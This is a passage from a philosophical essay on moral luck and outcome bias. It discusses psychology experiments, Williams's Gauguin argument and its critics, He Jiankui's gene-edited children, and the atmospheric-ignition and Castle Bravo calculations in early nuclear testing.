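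This defence doesn't work if the judge already knows the odds and everything else the decision-maker knew. The surgery case states the odds, but participants might doubt that the odds in medicine are ever known so precisely. Baron and Hershey therefore ran a version with 29 people in which the physician who made the decision did not perform the operation and had no information that the participants lacked. They also discarded the ratings of anyone who thought outcomes should count. Decisions that ended well still scored 2.9 points higher on a scale from −30 to 30. Participants also predicted that the physicians whose decisions ended well would be more competent in future, by 3.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Both differences are small, but it is hard to see what could justify them.

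Another experiment replaced the medical decision with a bet on a fair roulette wheel, where the odds were known and there were no warning signs to miss. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On the scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision to gamble 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

Participants even judged the man by the result of a gamble he didn't take. If he chose the certain $200 and then learned that the wheel would have paid him nothing, his decision scored 15.1. If he learned that he would have won $300, it scored 9.3, though he went home with $200 in both cases. The participants were rating how well he had thought, which was the same in both cases, so the difference can't be justified in the way G. E. Moore could justify calling the act wrong, by pointing out that the gamble would have paid more.

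In the last experiment, the person who lost made the better decision. Each of 111 students imagined a classmate choosing decks of cards for both of them. They would each win $20 if the card drawn was red. One deck was half red, and the other was a "mystery deck" of unknown mix. In one version, the classmate tries the mystery deck, draws a red card, puts it back, switches to the half-red deck and wins again. The switch is a mistake, because a red card is evidence that the mystery deck contains a lot of red. If every mix was equally likely at the start, the chance of a second red card from the mystery deck is about two thirds. A classmate who draws a black card from the mystery deck is right to switch.

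After two wins, 13 students became more willing to let this classmate choose for them again and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. Most of the rest didn't change their minds. Those who did mostly preferred the classmate who had switched for no good reason and won.

### Wrongness, blame and punishment

A badly made decision need not be a moral wrong, so these results don't show how people judge wrongness. *Crime and punishment*, by the psychologist Fiery Cushman (2008), compared how far moral judgements depend on what an agent wanted, believed and caused, and on what happened in the end. People called an act wrong mainly to the extent that the agent wanted and expected harm, whether or not any occurred, as Kupfer et al. (2026) summarise the finding in *Mental states*. In *Crime and punishment*, however, judgements of blame and punishment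 depended both on the agent's state of mind and on whether she had caused harm.

If that is right, most people would say Bill's game of roulette was about equally wrong whether or not the revolver fired, but would punish him more if Joe died.

In *No luck for moral luck* (2019), the philosophers Kneer and Machery tested these judgements with a story much like Nagel's. A mother runs a bath for her two-year-old son, tells him to stand beside the tub, and leaves the room for five minutes to answer the phone. In one version the mother, Anna, returns to find that her son has drowned, while in the other the mother, Beth, finds her son standing where she left him.

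Among 196 people who each read about only one mother, those who read about Anna judged her more harshly. The effect was moderate for wrongness (*d* = 0.44) and blame (0.39) and large for punishment (0.79). Another 95 people read both stories before rating both women. Of these, 89% called the two acts equally wrong and 87% called the women equally blameworthy, but only 64% thought they deserved the same punishment. The figures were similar, at 89%, 83% and 55%, among 320 people given a second story, about toymakers who use a new supplier's paint without testing it for lead.

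Kneer and Machery conclude that most people don't share the intuition behind the puzzle of moral luck, and that the puzzle therefore hardly arises. About three quarters of another group also rejected moral luck for wrongness and blame when asked about it in general terms, without any stories. So the result probably doesn't just reflect a wish to look consistent among people who, like some of Baron and Hershey's students, saw two nearly identical stories.

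The conclusion is still too strong. A person can sincerely say that Anna and Beth are equally to blame and still be unable to feel the same way about them. If the puzzle is about reactions like that, we can't dissolve it by asking people for their considered opinions. Philosophers such as Hartman and Michael Moore would also say that Anna is more to blame, and their view doesn't depend on most people agreeing.

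Kneer and Machery also disagree with Cushman about blame. In their results, judgements of blame followed the same pattern as judgements of wrongness, whereas Cushman found that they followed the same pattern as judgements of punishment. Cushman suggested to them that the wording may explain the difference, since he asked about "blame" and they asked how "blameworthy" the women were. The dispute about the two drunk drivers is over what the drivers deserve, which seems closer to "blameworthy".

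In a further study, 566 people each read one story and rated either wrongness or punishment. On average, Anna's act scored 6.00 out of 7 for wrongness and Beth's scored 5.17. The child's survival made people somewhat more lenient, but they still thought Beth had done something seriously wrong.

### The flood that looked likely afterwards

Outcomes may affect these judgements by changing how probable the harm seems. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency, once we know that an event happened, to think it was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 by telling people how a story ended and asking them how probable that ending would seem to people who hadn't been told it. Their answers were higher than the probabilities that people who hadn't been told actually gave.

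The bath case gave a similar result. People who read that the boy drowned put the probability of an accident at 59% on average, and people who read that he was fine put it at 47%. Kupfer et al. describe a "backwards inference", in which people work back from an outcome to what the agent must have had in mind. Kneer and Machery found little sign of this, because participants thought that Anna and Beth had been about equally aware of the danger. But participants were more inclined to say that Anna *should* have been aware of it than that Beth should have. The higher probability estimates explained nearly all of this difference, which in turn explained part of the harsher verdict on what Anna did.

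Studies of car accidents point the same way. In *They should have known better*, whose second study had 341 participants, the outcome only slightly affected how blameworthy people thought a driver was and how wrong they thought her action was, mostly because a bad outcome made her seem more negligent. But most people punished the driver severely only if she had been negligent and the outcome was also bad.

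Raising one's estimate of the risk after an accident can be reasonable. Readers of the bath story don't know how likely the boy was to climb in, and if he did so within five minutes, he may have been the kind of child who climbs into things. Nobes et al. (2023) ask whether such effects come from hindsight bias or from a more rational updating of judgements. But even if Anna's son was in more danger than Beth's, that doesn't make Anna more negligent unless she could have known it.

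Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, tried to settle the question with ten experiments and 2,043 participants. In their main story, Ms Russel runs a strawberry farm and houses her workers beside a river that flooded two years ago. She believes it won't flood this year, and spends the flood-protection money on new kitchens for them. In one ending the river stays low, and in the other an unexpected storm floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children.

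Learning of the flood made people think it had been more likely all along and that Ms Russel had weaker reasons to expect a dry year. The second change is harder to defend as updating on new evidence, because she has the same information in both versions.

Kneer and Skoczeń then looked for ways to remove the effect. Some participants estimated the odds before they learned the ending. Others read that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood at 5%. The table shows how much the bad ending affected four judgements, measured as Cohen's *d*.

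| What participants did | Probability of a flood | Negligence | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the story with one ending | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Estimated the odds before the ending | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Read the expert's figure of 5% | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.63 |

Writing down an estimate in advance helped only a little. The expert's figure removed almost all of the difference in perceived probability and about half of the effect on blame and punishment. Describing both endings before saying which one happened also roughly halved the effect on blame and cut the effect on punishment by more.

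Hindsight therefore seems to explain much, but not all, of why people are harsher after a disaster. The effects in the last row are hard to explain as fair inference about the odds, since everyone had the same expert's figure. However, more than half the participants still gave a probability above 5%, so they may not have fully believed the expert. The remaining effect on negligence wasn't statistically significant, but with 169 people the experiment could easily have missed a small one. In a second story, about a man who speeds through an intersection, the remaining effect was similar for blame (0.40) and larger for punishment (1.12).

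### Near misses

Most of these stories end either in disaster or with nothing happening. In a near miss, the danger becomes apparent but chance prevents the harm. Suppose the heart patient's heart stops during the operation and restarts for reasons nobody in the room understands. He goes home well, so the operation counts as a success, but his surgeon has good reason to be frightened.

Outcome bias could lead people to overlook that reason. For example, a spaceflight manager might approve a launch despite a known fault, and the crew might get home only by luck. People who judge by results could give that manager as much credit as one whose mission went smoothly, and the manager might then be more willing to take the same risk again.

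That would be more worrying than an unfair rating of a surgeon, because it would affect what people do next. A near miss can be reassuring if a safeguard caught the problem as intended. But if only luck prevented the disaster, people who count the event as a success have ignored a warning.

### Whether a psychological cause refutes a moral claim

Suppose the taxi driver lands on the far side of the canal, and a passenger feels that the jump was all right after all. She has reason to distrust this feeling, because people in the roulette experiment thought better of a gamble that won even when the result was no evidence of how well the gambler had chosen. She would probably feel some of the same relief and approval whether or not a safe landing can justify a jump, so her feeling is poor evidence that the landing justified this one.

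That doesn't show that outcomes never justify decisions. Every moral belief has some psychological cause, including the belief that Anna and Beth are equally to blame. People who compare the two women side by side may be responding partly to the experiment drawing attention to the only difference between them. Someone who agrees with Nagel about revolutions could also object that to call the effect a "bias" is to assume what the experiments are supposed to show. If results help to justify decisions, people who take them into account are responding to something relevant.

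The objection fails for the judgements Baron and Hershey asked for, because a wheel that spins after a man has chosen can't improve the thinking behind his choice. It is stronger for punishment. Between a third and a half of the people who compared Anna with Beth, or the two toymakers, would still have punished them differently, though they almost certainly noticed that luck was the only difference. They may have been thinking of deterrence, or of what a bereaved family needs, but neither implies that the luckier person made a better decision.

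Hindsight bias is easier to argue against, since it involves a mistake about the facts. Someone who condemns Ms Russel because the flood was "bound to happen" relies on a false premise if the chance was 5%, and ought to reconsider on learning the true figure. The same goes for someone who excuses the taxi driver because the jump "was never really dangerous". But a defender of retrospective justification can accept the true odds in both cases and still claim that the jump was reckless when the driver made it and that success justified it anyway. Experiments about misjudged probabilities don't bear on that claim.

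## Gauguin leaves his family: whether success can justify a gamble afterwards

The best-known argument that success can justify a decision afterwards is in Bernard Williams's "Moral Luck", the 1976 paper that also contains the lorry driver example. He revised the paper for a 1981 collection with the same title. His main example is a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who leaves his wife and children in France for the South Seas, hoping that life there will make him a real painter.

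This Gauguin knows that leaving will hurt his family badly, accepts that they have a claim on him, and goes anyway. Neither he nor anyone else can tell whether he has the talent. Williams thinks that only success could justify the choice. Gauguin will have grounds for thinking he was justified in leaving if he becomes a great painter, but none if he turns out to be a poor one.

Williams considers three moral rules that could have settled, before Gauguin left, whether leaving was justified. The first lets great artists neglect their families, but Gauguin did not yet know whether he was one. The second lets anyone who is convinced he is a great artist do the same, which would excuse people who are deluded about their talent. Requiring the conviction to be reasonable seems better, but Williams asks what would make it reasonable, and whether Gauguin is supposed to consult professors of art.

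Someone who judges decisions by the evidence could still assess Gauguin's choice before its outcome was known. Few people who give up everything to paint succeed as he did, so his odds were poor, and the harm to his family was certain. Williams argues that Gauguin himself won't mainly judge the choice this way when he looks back on it.

Usually people can separate how well they decided from how things went. A woman who sets out in good time and misses her train because of an accident on the road may wish she had left earlier, but she has no reason to leave earlier in future. Williams thinks we take this view of most decisions because we will face many more like them, and we identify more with our way of deciding than with any single result. Gauguin won't face this decision again, and it will shape the person who later judges it. The argument can be set out like this:

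1. The choice is justified for Gauguin if his deepest regrets, looking back, cannot be about having made it, and unjustified if they must be.
2. If he succeeds, painting will give his life much of its meaning, so he can't deeply regret the choice that made it possible.
3. If he fails as a painter, the project he left for will look worthless, and his deepest regret will be that he left.
4. Nobody can know when he leaves which of these will happen.
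5. So nobody can know when he leaves whether the choice is justified, and only the result can make it so.

This argument doesn't justify the taxi driver in jumping the canal. Williams says that a large risk with a large result isn't enough. The result also has to shape what the person finds significant in life, and arriving five minutes early can't do that.

### Failing as a painter and failing by accident

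Williams thinks that only failing as a painter would show that Gauguin was wrong to leave. Suppose instead that he is injured on the way to Tahiti and can never paint again. His family has then suffered for nothing, and he has no justification, because he hasn't succeeded. But the accident doesn't show that he lacked talent, so it doesn't show that he was wrong to leave.

Williams calls luck from outside the project, such as whether Gauguin is injured, *extrinsic*, and the luck of turning out to have the talent *intrinsic*. Gauguin needs both kinds to succeed, but only bad intrinsic luck would show that he was unjustified.

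In Gauguin's case the intrinsic luck lies almost entirely in him, but it can also lie in someone else. In Tolstoy's novel, Anna Karenina leaves her husband and son to live with Count Vronsky, and the relationship breaks down because too much depends on it. If Vronsky had died in an accident, her new life would have ended without being discredited. But Williams would count Vronsky's suicide as an intrinsic failure, even though the act was his.

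*Luck and Responsibility According to Bernard Williams* argues that there is no internal luck, because a success that results from something internal to a project, such as Gauguin's talent, isn't a lucky one. Williams's answer is that the talent was luck relative to Gauguin's deliberations. Gauguin had no way of knowing that he had it, so for all he knew, he was ruining several lives and would still turn out to be a bad painter.

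### Justified to whom

Williams admits that success may not allow Gauguin to justify himself to his family. They can go on resenting what he did, and his success as a painter doesn't oblige them to accept his reasons.

Nagel thought this concession undermined the example. If success can't help Gauguin justify himself to others but still determines his deepest feelings about his life, then those feelings need not be moral, and the case doesn't show that morality depends on luck. A moral verdict would have to follow from something anyone could have said before he left, such as "If I become a great painter, I will be justified by success, and if I don't, leaving will be unforgivable."

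Nagel applies the same requirement to his own claim that success can justify a revolution. He insists that this judgement is timeless and doesn't depend on the revolutionary seeing things differently after winning. On his view, it was true all along that the revolution would be justified if it succeeded. He therefore lets outcomes matter without saying that the justification arises later, which puts him closer to someone who judges acts by all the facts, including future ones.

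Williams replied that an act can be morally justified even if some people still have justified complaints about it. A politician may have to cheat or injure some people to achieve a good result that the rest of us have reason to welcome. The victims' complaints are still justified, and nobody can demand that they drop them. Williams nevertheless allowed that perhaps we should accept that Gauguin's justification isn't a moral one. Rosell, in *Un postimpressionista pels mars del sud*, separates two issues in the example: how moral justification relates to rational justification, and whether morality is vulnerable to luck. Rosell broadly agrees with Williams's conclusions but offers corrections.

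Williams's argument about Gauguin is not enough to excuse imposing a risk on others. Williams argues that a man can be justified *for himself* in a choice that others rightly hold against him, so Gauguin's wife could accept this and still say that he wronged her.

### "I'll be glad I did it"

Even the claim that Gauguin is justified for himself depends on how he will feel when he looks back. People often reason from such feelings in advance. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Elizabeth Harman (2009) describes deciding whether to work on a paper or go to the cinema. She concluded that she should work because she would be glad the next day that she had, which seems sensible.

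Suppose a fourteen-year-old girl is thinking about having a baby. She knows she would love the child and be glad it exists. If she reasons as Harman did about the paper, she will conclude that she should get pregnant now. Nearly everyone thinks she should wait, even though the gladness she predicts would be reasonable and wouldn't depend on a factual mistake.

Harman thinks the reasoning relies on a hidden principle, which she calls Reflection for Desires. The girl's argument would then be:

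1. If I have a baby now, I will later prefer to have had it, and this preference will be reasonable.
2. I won't be worse informed then, or a worse judge of what matters.
3. If I can foresee a reasonable preference of this kind, I should have it already.
4. So, if I am going to have a baby now, I should prefer to do so, and it is the right choice.

Harman rejects the third step because what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom we love, and whom we love changes over time. The mother reasonably prefers a world that contains her child, even if she admits that waiting would have been much better for her. The girl doesn't yet have a child to love, so she doesn't have this reason to prefer that world. A principle similar to the third step may be true of beliefs, because beliefs always aim at the truth, and a better-informed future self is a kind of expert on it.

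One could object that the girl would also be glad if she waited, since she would then love a different child, and so her reasoning favors neither choice. Harman replies that we tend to treat such cases as ones where you can't go wrong, whereas the girl clearly can. How glad a person would be doesn't settle the matter either. In another of Harman's examples, Mary has four children and is only just coping. A fifth would leave the family considerably worse off, but if she had one, she would be far more intensely glad of that child than of having sensibly stopped at four.

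Harman treats future gladness as evidence, often good evidence, that a choice is right. For example, she will be glad she worked on her paper because working was the better option. Gladness no longer supports the choice when it has another source, such as love for someone who exists because of the choice, or being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

Gauguin's gladness seems to have a source of the latter kind. After twenty years of painting, he may be unable to see himself in the family man he would have been in Paris. If so, he would be glad he left whether or not leaving was right, and his gladness is weak evidence either way.

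### Being unable to regret a wrong

The philosopher R. Jay Wallace attacks Williams's argument more directly. In his book *The View from Here* (2013), he accepts that a successful Gauguin can't wish he had stayed at home, but denies that this justifies him. Wallace (2016), in *Précis of The View from Here*, summarises the mechanism, which he calls the "affirmation dynamic". When we are deeply attached to a person or a project, we are committed to preferring that whatever it depended on should have happened too. Applied to Gauguin, the argument is:

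1. Gauguin is deeply attached to his life as a painter.
2. He could not have had that life without leaving his family.
3. Someone who is attached to a thing in this way can't wish, on balance, that a necessary condition of it had been absent.
4. So Gauguin can't wish, on balance, that he had stayed.
5. But people can be unable to wish away a decision that was wrong, as the young mother is.
6. So his inability to regret leaving doesn't show that he was justified.

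Williams needs the fifth step to be false, and the example of the young mother makes that hard to believe. Wallace also describes consequences that would be much worse for Williams. Suppose a man's great-grandparents met in a refugee camp during a pointless war. His daughter would not exist without the war, so his love for her commits him to preferring that it happened. If being unable to regret something were enough to justify it, his love for her would justify the war.

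Nagel resists this part of Wallace's theory. In his review of the book for the London Review of Books, he suggests a limit on how far into the past our attachments commit us, so that we can take most of history as given. But he agrees that regret is separate from justification, and reports a simpler example. A friend breaks a promise to drive you to the airport, and you miss a flight that crashes and kills everyone. You can't regret that he let you down, but he still should have kept his promise.

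Some readers think Wallace gets Williams's argument backwards. Carla Bagnoli suggests that Gauguin's project gave him good enough reasons to leave, and that this explains why he later had no regrets. Wallace replies in *Replies to Symposiasts on The View from Here* (2016) that Williams made the justification depend on a success that came years later. If Gauguin's reasons were already good enough in Paris, it is hard to see why he needed to succeed.

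According to Nagel's review, Wallace thinks Gauguin should feel deeply ambivalent when he looks back, because he wronged people who still exist and still have a claim against him. The young mother is in a different position, because the person with the strongest complaint about her decision is her child, who is glad to be alive.

### A later defence: wrong, but beyond blame

Salow, in *Partiality and Retrospective Justification*, defends part of Williams's view. Salow agrees with Harman and Wallace that a later change of heart can't make a wrong act right, but argues that it can make remorse and blame inappropriate. Whether it does depends on what has changed. Salow compares a successful Gauguin with one who bets the family's savings on a single number at roulette and wins, and with one who proves to be a gifted painter but soon falls too ill to paint.

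| | Is he glad he did it, knowing the result? | Does he approve of it by his new values, using only what he knew at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to Tahiti and succeeds | Yes | Yes |
| Bets the savings and wins | Yes | No |
| Goes to Tahiti and falls ill | No | Yes |

Salow thinks only the kind of approval in the last column protects a person from blame. The gambler is glad to be rich, but he feels sick when he remembers what he risked, and his family can blame him as much as they like.

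Salow argues for this with a rescue case. Omar can save three children on one island or a single child on another, who is your daughter but means nothing special to him. He ought to save the three, but he saves her. Salow thinks that you could admit he did wrong and yet couldn't reasonably blame him, because you would have done the same in his place and been right to. Gauguin's later self is in a similar position towards his earlier self, because he has gained reasons to value art since he left. So he shouldn't feel remorse. And since blaming people means calling on them to feel remorse, Salow argues that others shouldn't blame him either.

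This last step is hard to accept when the victim is the one blaming. Gauguin's wife would have to stop blaming him because he had come to care more about painting. Salow considers limiting the conclusion to third parties but tentatively prefers to apply it to victims too. He allows that victims may still be upset and perhaps demand compensation. He also doubts that art gave Gauguin a reason strong enough to outweigh his family.

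Even if the argument works, it does not justify most of the risks that people impose without causing harm. Like the man at the roulette table, the taxi driver who lands his jump safely has learned how the gamble turned out but has acquired no new values that would make it look reasonable.

### He Jiankui's gene-edited children

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. A third child from his project was born the next year. He had used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, to try to disable the gene CCR5, because most strains of HIV need the protein it makes to enter cells. The fathers in the project had HIV and the mothers did not.

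The children stood to gain very little. Clinics can already wash the sperm of a father with HIV so that he doesn't infect his child, and He Jiankui's team did this too. The editing could at best protect the children from catching the virus later in life, which people can avoid in other ways.

The risks were harder to estimate. CRISPR can cut DNA in the wrong place, which might cause cancer or another disease many years later. It can also change some of an embryo's cells and miss others. According to the data He Jiankui presented, one twin still had a working copy of the gene, and the edits hadn't reproduced the natural mutation known to protect people against HIV. The twins might also pass any harmful change to their descendants. The parents had agreed to take part, but their consent form described the project as developing an AIDS vaccine.

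In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. Nobody had shown that the children were injured, and the prosecution didn't need to. According to the state news agency Xinhua, the court found that he and two colleagues had no licence to practise, had forged ethical review documents and had knowingly broken the rules in pursuit of fame and profit.

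The outcome could still have affected He Jiankui's sentence. Under Chinese law, this offence carries up to three years in prison in serious cases without injury, three to ten years if the offender seriously damages a patient's health, and at least ten if the patient dies. He Jiankui received three years, the longest term available for the conduct alone.

Since his release in 2022, He Jiankui has said that all three children are healthy. In 2023 he told *The Guardian* that he had acted too quickly. A year later he told the Japanese newspaper *Mainichi Shimbun* that he was proud of having helped the families. He also told the newspaper that sequencing had found no unintended changes in the children's genomes, and offered this as evidence that the editing was safe. These reports about the children's health come from He Jiankui himself, who has the most to gain from their being true.

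Even if they are true, we can learn little from three healthy children about how dangerous the editing was. If each had faced an independent one-in-five chance of serious harm, there would still have been a 51% chance that all three escaped it (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The twins are also only eight, and some of the possible harms would take decades to appear.

The parents probably have a stronger reason than He Jiankui to be glad. China did not allow people with HIV to use assisted reproduction, and provincial investigators found that his team had sent other people to take blood tests in the fathers' place. Without the project, these particular children would probably never have been born. Their parents can hardly wish it had never happened, and the children may one day feel the same.

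Wallace's theory predicts the parents' gladness, and Harman's explains why it doesn't support He Jiankui. The parents are glad because they love their daughters. If the editing had damaged the girls' health, their parents would presumably love them just as much and might still be unable to wish the project had never happened. Since they could feel this way whether or not the editing was safe, their gladness can't show that the editing was reasonable.

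He Jiankui is less like Gauguin than like another of Williams's examples, a trustee who gambles with money belonging to children. Williams says that even if all the winnings would go to the children, success doesn't begin to remove the objection, because the money was never the trustee's to gamble with. He Jiankui might prefer the comparison with Gauguin, since he staked his career on a project that nobody could be sure would succeed. On Williams's account, success might then justify him in his own eyes.

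Embryo editing may eventually become safe and common, and some people would then call He Jiankui a pioneer. In June 2026, researchers reported editing human embryos with a newer technique that may make it possible to engineer them (*Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions*, The Irish Times, 2026). But the success of a different technique wouldn't show that his was safe in 2018. Before doctors could use such a method responsibly, other people would have to do the testing that he skipped.

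Other experiments with gene editing have gone much worse. A six-year-old girl in China died in 2025 after receiving an experimental gene therapy for a condition that didn't threaten her life, as CBS News reported in *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing*. We can't infer the odds in He Jiankui's project from her death, since he edited embryos. But if one of the twins born from his project had died, outcome bias alone would have made people condemn him far more harshly.

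### What a good outcome can change

A good outcome can give people a reason not to regret what someone did. The young mother and the parents of the edited twins both have such a reason. But that reason comes from attachments that didn't exist when the person decided, so it couldn't have counted in favour of the decision. Some kinds of regret can also remain, as with Salow's gambler, who is glad that he won but still horrified that he played.

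The outcome can also change how much compensation is due. If the edited children stay healthy, there is no illness to compensate them for. They may still need check-ups for the rest of their lives, and He Jiankui could fairly be asked to pay for these, because the risk itself would make them necessary. Gauguin's success, by contrast, does not reduce what he owes his family. If he grew rich and sent them a great deal of money, he would be compensating them for a wrong, which would make little sense if his success had already cancelled that wrong.

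Finally, a good outcome can give us reasons to take care of what resulted from the decision. A museum should look after Gauguin's paintings, and doctors should look after the edited children as they would any others. These reasons hold however the paintings or the children came to exist. If Gauguin had stolen his canvas and paint, the museum would have just as much reason to preserve the paintings, but nobody would conclude that the theft had been all right.

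Gauguin's defender can still say that the paintings were so valuable that leaving was right, given all the facts. That claim is about whether the act itself was wrong, and someone who judges acts by their actual results might accept it. But as with the taxi's safe landing, his success would only show that the choice had been right all along.

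## The Trinity and Castle Bravo tests: one calculation that held and one that failed

The taxi driver knows that the jump has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and Bill knows that one chamber in six is loaded. People who take real risks seldom know the odds, and sometimes they can't tell whether there is any danger at all. For example, some of the physicists who built the first atomic bomb feared for a time that exploding it might kill everyone on Earth. The physicists did explode it, and later work showed that the disaster some of them had feared could never have happened.

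### The fear that the air would burn

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium or plutonium. Light nuclei release energy by fusing, but only at enormous temperatures. In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss whether a fission bomb could set off fusion in a container of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the bomb's heat would do to the nitrogen in the air. If each fusion released enough energy to make more nitrogen fuse, the reaction might spread around the world. There was a similar worry about the hydrogen in seawater.

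Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, took a train to Michigan to tell his superior, the physicist Arthur Compton. Citing Compton's memoirs, *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the two men concluded that only further experiments could confirm that the air wouldn't burn.

Hans Bethe, who later headed the theory division at the Los Alamos laboratory, calculated how easily two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to fuse. He described this in a 1991 interview, which Horgan transcribed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Bethe found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", and remembered that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. At Los Alamos, Teller had the physicist Emil Konopinski go through the problem in more detail.

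All of this was theory, as nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Wiescher and Langanke say that the physicists therefore could not rule out ignition before the test.

The Trinity test took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. Shortly beforehand, the physicist Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe understood this as a joke to relieve the tension, and said his own worry was that the bomb might fizzle. The Irish Times quotes James Conant, the president of Harvard, recalling that when he saw the fireball, he immediately thought the atmosphere had ignited.

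### What the physicists could show

The best-known calculation is in LA-602, a secret report that Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller issued in August 1946, thirteen months after the test. They reasoned roughly as follows:

1. The explosion heats the surrounding air until some nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough to fuse, and each fusion releases energy.
2. The fast nuclei produced by fusion share this energy with other nuclei, and some of it passes to electrons.
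3. The electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry their energy away.
4. The fire can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the X-rays remove it.

Where they were unsure of a number, they chose one that exaggerated the danger. For example, they assumed that nuclei colliding with enough energy would always fuse, and that each fusion would release 17.7 million electronvolts, the most they thought it could usefully supply. Even so, the energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature.

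At lower temperatures the energy losses were thousands of times greater than the gains, but at about 100 billion degrees they were only 1.6 times greater. To keep the reaction going, a fission bomb would have to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius to that temperature. This would take the energy from completely fissioning roughly a thousand tonnes of bomb fuel, far more than any fission bomb could release. Trinity fissioned about one kilogram. In a larger ball of air, a further effect would drain energy from the electrons and widen the margin between losses and gains.

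The report's abstract, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces in part, concludes that no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started". Konopinski, Marvin and Teller are more cautious on the final page. They mention a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way, and recommend further work because their argument is complex and lacks a satisfactory experimental basis.

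Häggström quotes this recommendation as though the physicists went ahead with Trinity in spite of it, but they wrote it a year after the test. Jason Matheny, then director of the Georgetown research centre CSET, makes the opposite mistake by saying that the calculations showing why ignition was impossible came only after Trinity. He also says that Fermi, by one account, put the chance of ignition as high as 10%. Bethe remembered doing his calculation in 1942, and said that Fermi never believed in the danger.

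Teller's letter to Fermi in October 1945 is a more useful indication of what the scientists knew that July. He wrote that a hydrogen bomb could not ignite the atmosphere, and added that in his opinion the risks had been greater at the first atomic test, because their conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. He was promoting the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive for making the earlier test look riskier. But his remark also fits the lack of measurements at the time.

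In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen fuses. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the young physicists who used it did not learn why anyone wanted the data. They found that nitrogen fuses less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed.

In 1975 an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* revived the old fear, and the Livermore weapons laboratory recalculated the problem by computer. Batzel (1975), the laboratory's director, reported the results in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*. His staff simulated a 375-megaton explosion, more than seven times the largest ever set off, and assumed that nitrogen was far more reactive than it is. The reactions in the air died out after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy. In a model sea with over 100 times the real amount of deuterium, fusion added 0.006%.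 Batzel concluded that a self-sustaining reaction was impossible in either the air or the sea.

### Compton's limit of three in a million

Many retellings add that Compton would let the project continue only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million, and that the physicists' estimate met this condition. The story comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in a Sunday newspaper supplement, based on an interview with Compton.

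The figure is uncertain. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives three in a million, while Horgan writes that Compton approved the test after calculating odds of slightly less than one in three million, about a ninth as large. Nautilus also found that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and questioned how much of the interview really took place. The calculation in LA-602 doesn't support the story either, because it compares energy gained with energy lost and doesn't produce a probability.

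The limit of three chances in a million is also hard to reconcile with the article's most famous remark, that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. Someone who meant this literally would not have accepted any chance of ending mankind.

Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and that ignition was impossible, not a matter of probabilities. He was describing events from decades earlier, and he had an interest in showing that he and his colleagues had not risked destroying the world. But he had done the first calculation himself, and his account fits the later physics, so Buck's story is probably best treated as a legend.

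Bethe's reply, though, leaves out the possibility that he was mistaken before the test about whether the atmosphere could burn. He was right that the answer didn't depend on chance, but a physicist can still sensibly put a probability on having made a mistake.

### Castle Bravo

Nine years after Trinity, the successors of the same scientists made a serious mistake about a different nuclear reaction. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15 (Nielsen 2026, *Which Future?*). The difference was equal to about 600 Hiroshima bombs.

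The bomb's fuel contained lithium-6 and lithium-7. The designers knew lithium-6 would contribute to the explosion but assumed lithium-7 would do nothing. In fact, the lithium-7 turned into tritium much faster than they had expected, and tritium is a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily.

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, adds that the laboratory had gone to the trouble of removing much of the lithium-7 beforehand. What was left still produced more energy than the lithium-6. (Ord gives the expected yield as 5 megatons, but most accounts say 6.)

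The explosion spread radioactive fallout over a much larger area than planned. Nielsen writes that it exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation and caused many deaths, though the number is disputed. The American government at first denied that the explosion had harmed the Marshall Islanders. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had left the atomic bomb project during the war, published a paper showing that it had.

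The Castle Bravo bomb contained so much lithium-7 that it was always going to explode with far more than 6 megatons, and a better-informed physicist could have said so in advance. The islanders were in danger because of a fact about lithium that the designers had got wrong, not because of the kind of bad luck that a gust of wind under the taxi would be.

### How far to trust a calculation

Ord uses Castle Bravo to question how well the earlier physicists handled the fear of ignition. He gives them credit for taking it seriously, since some scientific teams would have dismissed it. But they worked in secret, without outside review, on a weapon they wanted their country to have, and Ord thinks these were poor conditions for finding a mistake. He also argues that a few scientists from one country had no right to decide for everyone else that they had checked enough.

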